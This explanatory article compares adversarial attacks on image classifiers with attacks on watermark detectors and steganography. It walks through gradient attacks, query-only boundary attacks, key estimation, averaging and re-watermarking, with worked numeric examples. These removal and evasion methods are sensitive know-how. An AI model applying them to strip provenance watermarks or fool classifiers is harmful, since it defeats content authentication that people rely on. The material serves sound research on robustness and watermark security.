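# Black-box attacks common to adversarial examples and hidden messages, and forensic detection of adversarial images

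## What are adversarial examples, watermarks and steganography?

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. A digital watermark is a pattern that an owner hides in an image, a recording or a film so that a detector can find it later. Steganography is the practice of hiding a message in such a medium so that an observer cannot tell it is there. All three rely on changes too small for people to notice. Yet for years, researchers who studied adversarial examples had little contact with those who studied watermarks and steganography.

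Two 2018 papers linked adversarial examples to watermarking and steganography. In *Forgotten Siblings*, Quiring, Arp and Rieck described attacks on classifiers and watermark detectors in a single notation. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues used a test for hidden messages to flag adversarial images.

### Images as points in a space

A computer stores a grey-scale image as a grid of numbers, one for each pixel. Joining the rows of the grid end to end gives a single list of numbers, called a vector. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat an image h pixels high and w pixels wide as a point in a space of h × w dimensions, with every number scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A colour image needs three times as many dimensions, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The handwritten digits of MNIST,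 a test collection used throughout this literature, measure 28 by 28 pixels, so they have 784 dimensions.

A classifier is a function that takes such a point and returns a label. In its last steps, a neural network usually computes raw scores for the classes, called logits, and then applies a function called softmax to turn them into positive numbers that add up to 1. The label is the class with the largest number. The classifier divides the space into regions, one for each label, and the surface where the label changes is the decision boundary. A watermark detector divides the same space into two regions, marked and unmarked.

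Szegedy and colleagues first stated the search for an adversarial example formally in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Given an image x, a classifier f and a wrong label l, the task is to find the change r with the smallest length such that f(x + r) = l and every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1. This attack is targeted, meaning that the attacker chooses the wrong label beforehand; an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. The exact answer is hard to compute for a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and a loss that is small when the network assigns the label l.

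*On the Security of Machine Learning Beyond the Feature Space* (Quiring, 2021) describes a second formulation alongside the first. The attacker limits the amount of change in advance and pushes the image as far into the wrong region as that limit allows. Such an image lies further from the boundary, so it is more likely to keep its wrong label if the model changes a little, or to fool a different model.

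### Measuring the change

There are several ways to measure which change is "smallest". The L2 distance between two images is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences at each pixel. The L∞ (L-infinity) distance is the largest difference at any single pixel, so an attacker limited to an L∞ distance of ε may alter every pixel, but none by more than ε. Some attacks use L0, which counts the pixels that differ. Shifting all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 gives an L∞ distance of 0.1 and an L2 distance of 2.8, while turning one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 in both L∞ and L2. Carlini and Wagner point out that none of these measures matches human perception perfectly, and they leave finding a better one to future work.

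Watermarking researchers more often report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1, it equals 10 · log₁₀(1/MSE), where MSE is the mean of the squared differences. A higher PSNR means a closer copy. An ordinary image file stores each value as one of 256 levels. Changing every pixel by one level gives a PSNR of about 48 dB, and a change ten times as large lowers the PSNR by 20 dB. When Quiring and colleagues stripped watermarks from images, the resulting images averaged 39.38 dB against the unmarked originals. Vukotić, Chappelier and Furon (2020), in *Are Classification Deep Neural Networks Good for Blind Image Watermarking?*, call the distortion of two earlier schemes "quite high" at around 35 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of four or five levels.

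Work on adversarial examples has sometimes allowed much larger changes. Schöttle and colleagues, using MNIST, let pixel values change by as much as 0.5, and an image in which every pixel changed that much would score 6 dB. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the usual defence of large budgets on MNIST, which is that each pixel is in effect either ink or no ink, so people can still read the digit easily after every pixel has changed by 0.25. That is a fair argument about legibility, but a watermark designer wants the change to be invisible and would reject such an image.

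### Four gradient attacks

Most attacks on neural networks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This gradient is a list with one number per pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the whole list in one pass.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues changes an image in one step, setting x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ), where J is the loss for the correct label. Each pixel moves by ε in whichever direction makes the correct answer less likely. With ε = 0.25, the method raised a simple MNIST classifier's error rate to 99.9%. Carlini and Wagner note that FGSM is designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest change.

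Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats that step at a smaller size and, after each repetition, resets any pixel that has changed by more than ε to the nearest value within that limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and got nearly the same final loss every time. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, which is why PGD became a standard test of defences.

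Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises ‖r‖ + c · F(x + r) instead of fixing a budget for the perturbation r. F is a function of the logits that becomes negative once the network outputs the attacker's target label, and a binary search finds a suitable weight c. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) credits this search and the use of logits with making the perturbations smaller than those of earlier attacks. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the improvement over FGSM and DeepFool is largest in L2 distance.

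*DeepFool* (2015) treats the decision boundaries near the current image as flat, moves the image to the closest one, and repeats until the label changes. The shortest path from an image x to a flat boundary w·x + b = 0 is the perpendicular, which has length |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. Because a point exactly on the boundary is no use to an attacker, the method then overshoots slightly, for example by multiplying the total change by 1.02, the figure given in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019).

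These attack methods search over continuous values, but an image file stores whole numbers, so the attacker has to round the result. Rounding erases any change smaller than half a level, but the changes that survive can still be tiny. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, misclassify images by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, where the simplest steganographic programs hide their messages.

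### What the attacker can see

All four attacks assume white-box access, meaning the attacker knows the system's internals and can compute its gradients. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and look at outputs. Some systems return a score for each class, so the attacker can estimate the gradient by brightening a pixel slightly and checking whether the score for the correct label drops. Other systems return only a label. Almost all small changes leave the label the same, so the attacker learns something only at the decision boundary, where the label changes. Watermark detectors are commonly of this second kind, since they return only yes or no.

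The terms "black-box" and "gray-box" are not used consistently. Quiring's thesis calls a system that returns scores black-box and reserves "gray-box" for an attacker who knows, for example, the features and the type of learning algorithm but not the model's parameters. The earlier *Forgotten Siblings* used "gray-box" for access to scores. It is therefore safer to check what the attacker received in each result than to rely on the label.

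An attacker can still use white-box methods when a system withholds its gradients. The attacker collects the system's answers, trains a substitute model to imitate them, and runs FGSM or PGD on the substitute. Adversarial examples made for one model often fool another, which Carlini and Wagner cite as a reason to regard white-box access as a realistic assumption.

### Marks, messages and forgeries

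In the simplest watermarking scheme, the owner draws a random pattern v of small positive and negative values and adds it to the image x to get the marked image x̃ = x + v. The detector multiplies each pixel by the matching value of v, adds up the products, and reports a watermark if the sum exceeds a threshold. The products largely cancel for an unmarked image, but the watermark adds the term v·v to the sum. This term is a sum of squares, so it grows with the number of pixels even though no single pixel has changed much.

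This is "zero-bit" watermarking, in which the only information is whether the mark is present. The pattern acts as a secret key. The difficult part is making the mark robust enough to survive compression, noise removal and other ordinary processing. The owner is the defender, and the attacker wants to remove the mark without spoiling the picture, or to learn the pattern and forge it onto other pictures.

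In steganography, the sender embeds a message in a cover image to produce a stego image, and the priority is that nobody can tell stego images from cover images. A watermark's presence can be public, but the existence of a steganographic message must stay secret. Modern methods therefore estimate how noticeable a change would be at each pixel and make changes where they are least noticeable. Steganalysis is the opposing task of testing whether an image contains a message.

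Steganography research treats the steganographer as defending a secret and the steganalyst as attacking it. Schöttle and colleagues swap these roles to compare steganography with adversarial examples, and note in a footnote that they take no position on who is good or bad. The steganographer, like the maker of an adversarial example, alters an image so that it will pass a test, and the steganalyst's role corresponds to that of the classifier's designer. Readers of both literatures need to keep the swap in mind, because "attack" in a steganalysis paper usually means detection.

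In image forensics, a forger attacks and an investigator defends by looking for traces of editing. Forgers typically alter large connected areas to change what a picture shows, and some also hide the traces, which is called counter-forensics. Schöttle and colleagues judged adversarial examples to be closer to steganography than to forgery because, like steganography, they work by adjusting individual pixel values.

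### "Accidental steganography"

Goodfellow and colleagues had already made the comparison in passing in 2014, while arguing that adversarial examples arise because neural networks behave much like linear functions. If a linear model scores an image by the weighted sum w·x, adding a change η shifts the score by w·η. When no pixel value may move by more than ε, the most effective change is η = ε · sign(w), which shifts the score by ε · m · n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values. The L∞ size of the change stays at ε however large the image is, but its effect on the score grows with n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with an average weight size of 0.01, moving each value in this way by one level out of 255 shifts the score by about 5.9.

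Goodfellow and colleagues called this a sort of "accidental steganography" because the model responds to the faint signal that lines up with its weights, even though the image contains far stronger signals. The arithmetic is the same as for the watermark detector above, with w in place of v. In both cases, a faint pattern adds up because it is aligned with the weights, while random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out. An experiment in the same paper supports this. A network trained on MNIST without precautions misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. Training it with random noise of the same size at every pixel reduced the error only to 86.2%, while training it on FGSM images reduced the error to 17.9%.

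The remark about steganography was only a simile, since nobody had composed a message and the "key" was whatever weights the training happened to produce. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) made the comparison literal by building a linear layer that leaves natural images unaffected but turns specially altered ones into other pictures the attacker chooses.

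### Two communities

Watermarking researchers have long dealt with attackers. Cox and Linnartz wrote about tampering with publicly detectable watermarks in 1997, and by 2006 the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack offered a general way to remove a watermark using only a detector's yes-or-no answers. Research on deceiving classifiers was under way by 2004, with spam filters among its early targets, and grew quickly after 2013. Quiring and colleagues found that researchers in the two fields had developed similar attacks and defences without noticing the overlap.

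The two fields probably stayed apart because watermarking papers appeared largely at signal-processing and multimedia conferences, while papers on adversarial learning appeared at machine-learning and computer-security ones, and each field had its own name for the same operation. The separation was never complete. Vukotić and colleagues trace the use of neural networks in watermark decoding back to well before the recent wave, and in 2013 Barni and Pérez-González proposed treating all signal processing that faces an adversary as one subject. But signal processing mostly borrowed from machine learning, with little borrowing in the other direction. Neural networks were already common in steganalysis and forensics by 2018, whereas Schöttle and colleagues knew of nobody who had applied established forensic methods to adversarial examples. They named *Forgotten Siblings* as the work closest to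 their own but disagreed with it on one point, arguing that the detection of adversarial examples belongs with steganalysis rather than with watermarking.

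## In what sense is fooling a classifier the same attack as erasing a watermark?

The two attacks are geometrically the same. Each starts from a point in a space of images and looks for the shortest move that takes the point across a decision boundary. Quiring and colleagues built their unified model on this observation and limited it to black-box attacks. The model leaves out how the boundary was created, and most objections to the model concern that omission.

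### Two spaces and two decision functions

A learning method represents each object to be classified as a vector of N numbers in a feature space F. The classifier is a function f that assigns −1 or 1 to every point of F. Quiring and colleagues use two classes only to keep the notation short. With a thousand classes, an attacker still crosses one boundary, towards one chosen class.

A watermark detector works in a media space M, where each point is a signal, such as the pixels of an image or the samples of a recording. The detector is a function g that assigns 1 to marked signals and −1 to unmarked ones. Many schemes first convert the pixels to frequencies or project them into a secret subspace, but the result is still a vector. Quiring and colleagues therefore write F ≅ M, meaning that the classifier's feature space F and the media space M have the same structure.

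The two attacks match most closely for images, because a classifier can use the pixels directly as features. Quiring points out that every valid point in media space corresponds to a real picture or recording, but that features and real objects usually have no one-to-one relation in areas such as source code or malware. An attacker who has found the right point in such a feature space still has to write a program with those features.

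The regions that the boundary separates are also similar in watermarking and classification. A watermark has to be robust, so the marked region includes many processed versions of the marked image. Likewise, a digit classifier's region for "5" has to include many ways of writing a 5.

### One minimisation problem

Let t be the change that the attacker makes and d(t) its size. An evasion attack on an image x solves the problem that Szegedy and colleagues posed in 2013:

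minimise d(t) subject to f(x + t) = y*

Here y* is the class the attacker wants. An oracle attack on a marked image x̃ solves this one:

minimise d(t) subject to g(x̃ + t) = y⁻

Here y⁻ is the output "unmarked". Only the names of the function, the starting point and the wanted output differ, so any method that solves one problem using outputs alone can at least be tried on the other. Quiring and colleagues used this in three case studies. One attacked a watermark through a substitute model, and the other two moved defences between the fields.

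The formulas simplify the problem slightly by leaving out the requirement that every pixel stay within its valid range. They also measure the change from the marked image, although someone removing a watermark would ideally end up near the unmarked original, which they have never seen.

An earlier version of the paper, *Fraternal Twins* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2017), used a single symbol for both functions. Watermarking researchers had concentrated on yes-or-no outputs because a detector usually doesn't need to return more. The preprint also mentions that in some evasion attacks, the altered input must resemble typical members of the target class as well as cross the decision boundary. Watermark removal has no obvious equivalent, since any faithful copy that the detector classifies as unmarked is enough.

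### A four-pixel example

In a four-pixel example, the secret pattern is w = (1, −1, 1, −1). The detector computes w·x/4 for an image x and reports a mark when the result is at least 1. The owner starts with the image (11, 9, 10, 10), which scores (11 − 9 + 10 − 10)/4 = 0.5. Adding w gives the marked image x = (12, 8, 11, 9) and raises the score by w·w/4 = 1, to 1.5.

The attacker has to lower the score by 0.5. The perpendicular path to the boundary points opposite to w. The change t = (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) has length √(4 × 0.25) = 1 and leads to (11.5, 8.5, 10.5, 9.5), which scores exactly 1. Any further step in the same direction makes the detector report "unmarked". Other changes of length 1 lower the score less. Brightening all four pixels by 0.5 leaves it at 1.5, and darkening only the first by 1 lowers it to 1.25. If the image file stores only whole numbers, the attacker can use (11,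 9, 10, 9), which scores 0.75 and lies 1.73 from the marked image.

Now suppose that nobody embedded anything, and a training algorithm has fitted a linear classifier to labelled four-pixel strips, with weights (1/4, −1/4, 1/4, −1/4) and threshold 1. The classifier labels strips that reach the threshold "striped" and the rest "plain". The strip (12, 8, 11, 9) scores 1.5, so it is "striped". The same t brings its score down to the threshold, and a slightly larger change in the same direction makes it "plain". Because the four weights are equal in size, t is also the FGSM step with ε = 0.5.

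The arithmetic is identical, but the two results mean different things. The owner moved the image a distance of 2 to embed the mark, and the attacker moved it halfway back, so the attacked image is closer to the original than the marked one was. The attacked strip, by contrast, has moved away from its natural state, and its new label is wrong. The model has no term for whether the output after the attack is true, so it does not capture this difference.

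### Copying the boundary

An oracle attack removes the mark from one image, but an attacker who recovers w can remove it from every image that carries it, and can also forge it. For example, the grey image (10, 10, 10, 10) scores 0. Adding w gives (11, 9, 11, 9), which scores 1, so the detector reports a mark that the owner never added. Quiring and colleagues call recovering w "watermark estimation" and pair it with model extraction, in which the attacker reconstructs a classifier.

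*Fraternal Twins* describes how to recover a linear classifier exactly. The attacker starts from a fixed point and changes one feature at a time until the label flips. From (12, 8, 11, 9), the label flips when the first or third pixel falls by 2, or when the second or fourth rises by 2. Doubling a weight would halve the distance needed, so the four distances give the relative sizes of the weights, and the directions give their signs. The procedure works equally well whether the weights were trained or randomly generated.

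For the general case, Quiring and colleagues adapted a closeness measure from earlier work on model extraction. The attacker looks for a copy f̂ such that

(1/|U|) · Σ d(f(x), f̂(x)) → 0

The sum runs over a set U of test points, and d is now 0 when the two outputs agree and 1 when they differ, so the expression is the share of test points on which the copy is wrong. The formula for watermarks is the same, with g in place of f.

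The choice of test points strongly affects this measure. Quiring and colleagues propose drawing them uniformly from the whole space, where nearly every point looks like television static. A detector with a false positive rate of one in a million would probably return "unmarked" for almost all of them, so a worthless copy that always returns "unmarked" would score close to zero. Quiring's thesis replaced the measure with two stricter goals. Fidelity is the probability that the copy agrees with the original on inputs from the expected data, and functional equivalence requires agreement at every point. The thesis defines watermark estimation by functional equivalence but notes that an approximate copy can still be good enough for removing or adding marks.

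Pairing the two attacks is open to dispute. *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) uses "watermarking security" only for resistance to attacks that estimate the secret key, and "adversarial robustness" for resistance to perturbations that mislead the detector. It notes that the older literature called these perturbation attacks oracle or sensitivity attacks. A perturbation allows one operation, such as erasing a mark, and may not work on other images, whereas the key lets an attacker write any message into any image.

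Quiring and colleagues similarly distinguish attacks on integrity from attacks on confidentiality, so the disagreement is about model extraction. Gesny and Giboulot criticise Google DeepMind's report on its SynthID-Image watermark for treating model extraction as part of watermarking security. That criticism is weak for the linear detector, because the same vector defines the boundary and serves as the key.

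One of Gesny and Giboulot's attacks also looks much like model extraction. In the learned watermarking systems they studied, a network turns the image into a vector z, and a final linear layer computes Wz + b to read out the message. If the owner keeps only that last layer secret, an attacker can embed known messages in n + 1 images, where n is the number of entries in z, and solve the resulting linear equations for W and b.

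Their case is stronger for attacks that need no detector, because a model based on queries and outputs doesn't cover them. For example, given enough watermarked images, an attacker can sometimes find the secret subspace by principal component analysis, which identifies the directions in which a set of vectors varies most.

### What the comparison leaves out

Quiring and colleagues concede that the two boundaries arise differently. A learned boundary has to separate the training data, while a watermark designer can choose almost any boundary that still detects the mark reliably. A defence that replaces the boundary with a new one may therefore suit a watermark detector but be useless for a classifier.

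Broken Arrows, a watermarking scheme that Furon and Bas published in 2008, was used in a public watermark-breaking contest. Its detector projects an image's wavelet coefficients, which describe detail at several scales, into a secret subspace and reports a mark if the resulting vector lies within a cone around a secret direction. Because the shape is known, the designer can calculate the false positive rate from the angle of the cone, whereas learned image classifiers normally have no comparable formula.

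According to Quiring and colleagues, an attacker faces the same situation in both fields once the boundary exists. The attacker does have the same problem to solve, but how much the image must change depends heavily on the kind of boundary. In *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, Gesny and Giboulot (2026) compared Broken Arrows with two learned schemes, Video Seal and TrustMark. They marked 200 photographs at 42 dB and set every detector to a false positive rate of one in a million. With white-box access, they erased the learned marks with changes of around 60 dB, equivalent to changing about one pixel value in fifteen by a single level. For Broken Arrows, they gave the attacker the secret key and computed the best possible attack. To succeed on every image, it needed changes of around 40 dB, which typically alter a pixel value by two and a half levels and are about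 as strong as the watermark itself.

Gesny and Giboulot attribute the gap to "blind spots" that finite training data leave in a learned detector's marked region. A simple bound explains why Broken Arrows avoids them. Suppose that moving an image by some distance moves its feature vector by at most L times that distance. If the feature vector must move a distance δ to reach the boundary, the image must change by at least δ/L. Broken Arrows has L = 1 because its wavelet transform preserves distances. Ordinary training doesn't keep L small, and when L is large the bound is too weak to be useful. A large L doesn't prove that a tiny successful change exists, but the white-box experiment found such changes.

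The same experiment bears on another difference that Quiring and colleagues conceded. They argued that white-box attacks on classifiers do not carry over directly to watermarks, because an attacker who knows the watermark or the original image has already succeeded. This is true of an attacker who has the original. Knowing the key helps less, since it lets the attacker find the smallest change that erases the watermark but does not make that change any smaller. In the four-pixel example, an attacker who knows w still has to move the image a distance of 1.

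Learned detectors weaken the concession further. Classical watermarking follows Kerckhoffs's principle, which allows everything about a system except its key to be public. The learned schemes that Gesny and Giboulot tested have no key, so publishing the detector gives an attacker the same white-box access that researchers assume when they attack classifiers. The two fields are therefore closer on this point in 2026 than in 2018.

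Some attacks apply to only one field. In data poisoning, for example, an attacker tampers with part of a classifier's training data. This attack doesn't work on a designed watermark, which has no training data. A learned watermark does have training data, so in principle this difference is shrinking too.

Quiring and colleagues regard one attack, averaging, as unique to watermarking. Suppose a pixel's brightness varies by about 50 levels from one image to the next. Averaging 10,000 images reduces that variation to about half a level, while a pattern added to all of them keeps its full strength. Subtracting a similar average of unmarked images then leaves a rough copy of the pattern. An attacker who has both the marked and unmarked versions of a single image can recover the pattern w with one subtraction: (12, 8, 11, 9) − (11, 9, 10, 10) = w.

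This attack is still used. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) describes a version that works with or without matching pairs of images. The attack depends on every image carrying the same pattern, so Broken Arrows keeps several patterns and uses the one nearest to each image. According to *SemBind* (2026), averaging largely fails against most schemes that embed the mark in an image generator's internal representation, because the resulting signal differs from image to image.

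Averaging can help attack some classifiers too, even though a classifier adds no pattern to the images. One of the simplest classifiers assigns an image to the class with the nearer average, and its weight vector is the difference between the two class averages. Anyone with enough examples of both classes can estimate that vector without querying the classifier.

### Does the model cover steganography?

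Quiring and colleagues wrote about watermarks, but *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) cites them for a unified notion of black-box attacks on both adversarial examples and deep steganography. Deep steganography uses two neural networks trained together, one to hide a secret, often an entire picture, in a cover image and the other to recover it.

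The 2018 equations do not cover this case, but they can be extended. Let h be the steganalyst's test, D the receiver's decoder and m the message. The steganographer's problem is then:

minimise d(t) subject to h(x + t) = "cover" and D(x + t) = m

Without the second constraint, the best solution is t = 0, because an untouched cover image should already pass the test. An evasion attack has to move an image across a boundary, whereas a steganographer starts with an image on the right side and pushes it towards the boundary by embedding the message.

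In the four-pixel image, several changes carry the same message, and the steganographer has to choose one that the steganalyst won't flag. Suppose the steganalyst flags any image for which w·x/4 is at least 1, and the receiver reads an even pixel as 0 and an odd pixel as 1. The cover (11, 9, 10, 10) scores 0.5 and reads 1, 1, 0, 0. To send 0, 1, 0, 1, the steganographer has to change the first and last pixels by one level each, and can move either of them up or down. All four options carry the message and have length √2. Three of them score 0.5 or less, but (12, 9, 10, 9) scores 1, so the steganalyst flags it.

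Schöttle and colleagues raise a deeper objection to equating the two fields. They describe each contest with two probability distributions. In steganalysis, P₀ is the distribution of cover images and P₁ that of stego images. In classification, P₁ is the distribution of images in the true class and P₀ that of images in the other classes. Both attackers want an image from P₁ to pass as one from P₀. But the steganographer's method produces P₁, so the steganographer can change the method until P₁ resembles P₀. Someone attacking a classifier cannot change either distribution and can only move individual images across the classifier's decision boundary.

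The two attackers therefore succeed in different ways. If stego images followed exactly the same distribution as cover images, no test could do better than guessing, so a steganographer can in principle defeat every possible steganalyst. Someone who makes adversarial digits can only exploit flaws in particular classifiers, because people still read the altered 5 as a 5 and a better classifier could do so too.

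The objection is sound as long as the classifier is compared to the steganalyst. A closer match compares the classifier to the receiver's decoder. Suppose that a forensic test h screens images before they reach the classifier. The attacker's problem becomes:

minimise d(t) subject to h(x + t) = "unaltered" and f(x + t) = y*

This problem has the same form as the steganographer's, with the label the attacker wants in place of the message. The attacker's method now shapes one of the distributions, the one for altered images. This supports Schöttle and colleagues' view that detecting adversarial examples belongs with steganalysis.

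Two differences remain. First, the steganographer and the receiver cooperate and can choose D together, while the attacker has to take f as it is. Second, the label is a very short message. Choosing one of 1,000 classes conveys about 10 bits, whereas hiding one bit in each pixel of an MNIST digit conveys 784 bits.

This helps explain Zhang and colleagues' citation. They describe deep steganography as easy to detect because it hides so much, which in effect drops the requirement to pass h. The remaining problem, finding a small change that makes a network produce a chosen output, has the same form as an evasion attack.

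### Embedding a watermark as an attack

An image owner who embeds a watermark also wants a small change that produces a chosen output. In the unified notation, these tasks differ only in where they start and what they require.

| Task | Starting image | Required output |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Correctly classified | f returns the wanted class |
| Watermark removal | Marked | g returns "unmarked" |
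| Watermark embedding or forgery | Unmarked | g returns "marked" |
| Steganography | Cover image | h returns "cover" and D returns the message |

Owners usually change the image more than is needed to cross the boundary, because a mark that barely crosses it would not survive compression. Broken Arrows moves the image as far past the boundary as the distortion limit allows, which corresponds to the fixed-budget form of an adversarial attack.

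Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026), in *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, observed that embedding a watermark and removing one are closely related problems, since embedding pushes the image towards detection and removal pushes it away. They inferred that watermarking tools should be good at erasing other watermarks, "almost by construction". They tested this by adding a second watermark to marked images, using eight original schemes, six attacking schemes and two image collections.

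For schemes that mark finished images, adding a second watermark with the same scheme consistently did the most damage. It reduced the detection rate of StegaStamp, Pixel Seal and Video Seal to nearly zero at a 1% false positive rate. No second watermark brought the detection rate of RoSteALS or ZoDiac below 50%.

The experiments show that re-watermarking is a practical attack that takes little effort, but its success does not follow from the similarity of the two problems. Embedding a second watermark pushes the image towards the second scheme's "marked" region, which may not lie in the direction of the first scheme's "unmarked" region. Suppose a second owner adds the pattern v = (1, 1, −1, −1) to the marked image (12, 8, 11, 9). The result, (13, 9, 10, 8), still scores 1.5 for w, because v·w = 0, and carries both marks. If the second owner instead uses the same scheme and adds −w to write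 the opposite bit, the score falls to 0.5 and the first mark disappears.

One scheme's effect on another therefore depends on how far the two use the same directions in image space. This fits the finding that a scheme is usually the most effective attack on itself. It also fits earlier work by Petrov and colleagues, cited by Bulychev and colleagues, which showed that different watermarks can often share an image with little loss of quality.

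ZoDiac erased the marks of Tree-Ring and Stable Signature. This result needs another explanation because both schemes work quite differently from ZoDiac, embedding the mark while a generator is producing the image. ZoDiac adds its own mark by passing the image through a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and regenerating images this way is one of the most effective known removal attacks. The regeneration may therefore have done more to erase the old marks than the new watermark did.

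## How does an attacker work from yes-or-no answers?

An attacker who sees only a "marked" or "unmarked" verdict, or a class label, can still solve the minimisation problem that watermark removal and evasion share. Quiring and colleagues distinguish two approaches. In a direct attack, the attacker keeps submitting altered images to the target and uses its answers to improve them. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the change on a substitute model. Direct attacks require only access to the target, but the early ones needed a very large number of queries.

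### Finding the boundary

A direct attack starts from an image that already gets the wanted answer, even if it looks nothing like the original. Someone removing a watermark can use a black picture, or turn the marked image's pixels grey until the detector stops reporting a mark. The decision boundary lies on the line between this starting image and the marked one. The attacker finds it by bisection, also called binary search, which means submitting the halfway blend, keeping the half of the line on which the answer changes, and repeating. Each query halves the remaining stretch, so ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the line's length.

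In the four-pixel example, the marked image (12, 8, 11, 9) scored 1.5 and the detector's threshold was 1. An attacker who doesn't know the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) can darken the image by blending it with black. The detector stops finding the mark when the image has lost a third of its brightness, at about (8, 5.3, 7.3, 6). This darkened image is 6.7 away from the marked one, although a change of length 1 would have been enough.

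To do better, the attacker has to learn which way the boundary faces. Brightening the first pixel by 0.1 raises the score by 0.025, so the detector reports the mark again until the attacker darkens the whole image by a further 1.7% of its original brightness. Brightening the third pixel has the same effect, while brightening the second or fourth makes the mark disappear 1.7% earlier. The four results are equal in size and have the signs +, −, +, −, which is the secret pattern. The attacker then returns to the marked image and bisects again, darkening the first and third pixels and brightening the other two. This finds the best possible change, which has length 1.

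These measurements work only at the boundary, where one pixel's tiny contribution can change the answer. If the boundary is curved, a direction measured at one point is accurate only near that point. The attacker then moves, uses bisection to return to the boundary, and measures again.

The Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack of 2006 puts this procedure in mathematical form. The task is to minimise the size d(t) of the change t while keeping the altered image x̃ + t on the boundary. An attacker who doesn't know the detector can't write that constraint down. The attack therefore replaces it with a function h(t) = αt, where bisection finds the number α that puts x̃ + αt on the boundary. What remains is a problem without a constraint:

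minimise d(h(t))

There is no formula for h, but the attacker can estimate its gradient by changing each entry of t in turn, bisecting again and recording how the distance changes. The attack also estimates second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes, and uses both in Newton's method. According to Quiring and colleagues, one round is enough when the boundary is flat. The attack is guaranteed to find the smallest change only when the boundary is convex, but researchers have also used it successfully on detectors with polynomial and even fractal boundaries.

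The weakness of this method is that it needs so many queries. An image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 entries, so at 10 queries per bisection, estimating the gradient once takes about 41,000 queries. An image of 512 by 512 pixels needs 2.6 million. In the first stage of the second "Break Our Watermarking System" (BOWS) contest, participants could query the detector only 30 times a day, so estimating one gradient for the smaller image would have taken almost four years.

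### From watermark detectors to classifiers

Watermarking researchers called these methods sensitivity attacks because they measure how sensitive the detector's answer is to each part of the image. *Analysis of the Sensitivity Attack against Electronic Watermarks in Images* (Linnartz and van Dijk, 1998) used the name a year after Cox and Linnartz's paper on publicly detectable marks. *Joint Detection-Estimation Games for Sensitivity Analysis Attacks* (El Choubassi and Moulin) treats the attack as a statistical problem, in which the attacker estimates the watermark from many detector outputs and then subtracts the estimate from the image. The paper derives a lower limit on the attacker's error, which designers can use to measure how much information a detector leaks.

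The early attacks targeted spread-spectrum marks, which include the simple additive watermark in the four-pixel example. *New sensitivity analysis attack* (2005) used the law of large numbers to prove that an early algorithm by Kalker and colleagues converges on the watermark. *The Return of the Sensitivity Attack* (Comesaña, Pérez-Freire and Pérez-González, 2005) described a general method that needs no knowledge of the detection function. In *Blind newton sensitivity attack* (2006), the same three researchers extended the method to forging marks and to schemes that adapt the mark to the image.

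The first BOWS contest, held from December 2005 to June 2006, challenged researchers to remove the watermark from three images of 512 by 512 pixels while keeping the PSNR as high as possible. In *Breaking the BOWS Watermarking System*, Comesaña and Pérez-González (2007) report attacking the system by guessing the key and with sensitivity attacks. In a later laboratory test, Quiring and colleagues ran the Blind Newton attack on 50 images of 128 by 128 pixels that carried a simple linear watermark. With no defence in place, the attack removed the watermark from all 50.

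Researchers attacking image classifiers arrived at the same kind of method about a decade later. They call it a decision-based attack, because the attacker sees only the final decision. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack and described it as the first effective attack of this kind on general classifiers and natural images. The attack starts from an image that already has the wrong label. It then alternates between random steps along the boundary and steps towards the original image, as *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) explains. The attacker keeps a step only if the label is still wrong.

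The Boundary Attack never measures the boundary's direction. Its final changes were about as small as those of gradient-based attacks, but according to *SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020), it needed around a million queries per image to reach them. *SurFree* also traces the history across both fields. Furon is one of the two designers of Broken Arrows, the watermark used in the second BOWS contest.

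Maho and colleagues argue that the watermarking literature from 1997 onwards already contained all the components of current decision-based attacks, including bisecting to reach the boundary, estimating the gradient there, and restricting the search to fewer dimensions. They describe HopSkipJump, a leading attack on classifiers from 2019, as "very similar" to the Blind Newton attack. The Boundary Attack's random steps also had a precedent in a watermark attack that John Earl published in 2007. The claim is fair about the components, but it leaves out the large reductions in the number of queries that came later.

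### Using fewer queries

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) saves queries by accepting a rough estimate of the direction. From a point on the boundary, the attacker submits many copies of the image, each with a different small random change. The attacker adds up the random changes that produced the wrong label and subtracts those that did not. The parts that run along the boundary mostly cancel, leaving a direction that points roughly straight across it. The attacker takes a step in that direction, bisects back towards the original image and starts the next round.

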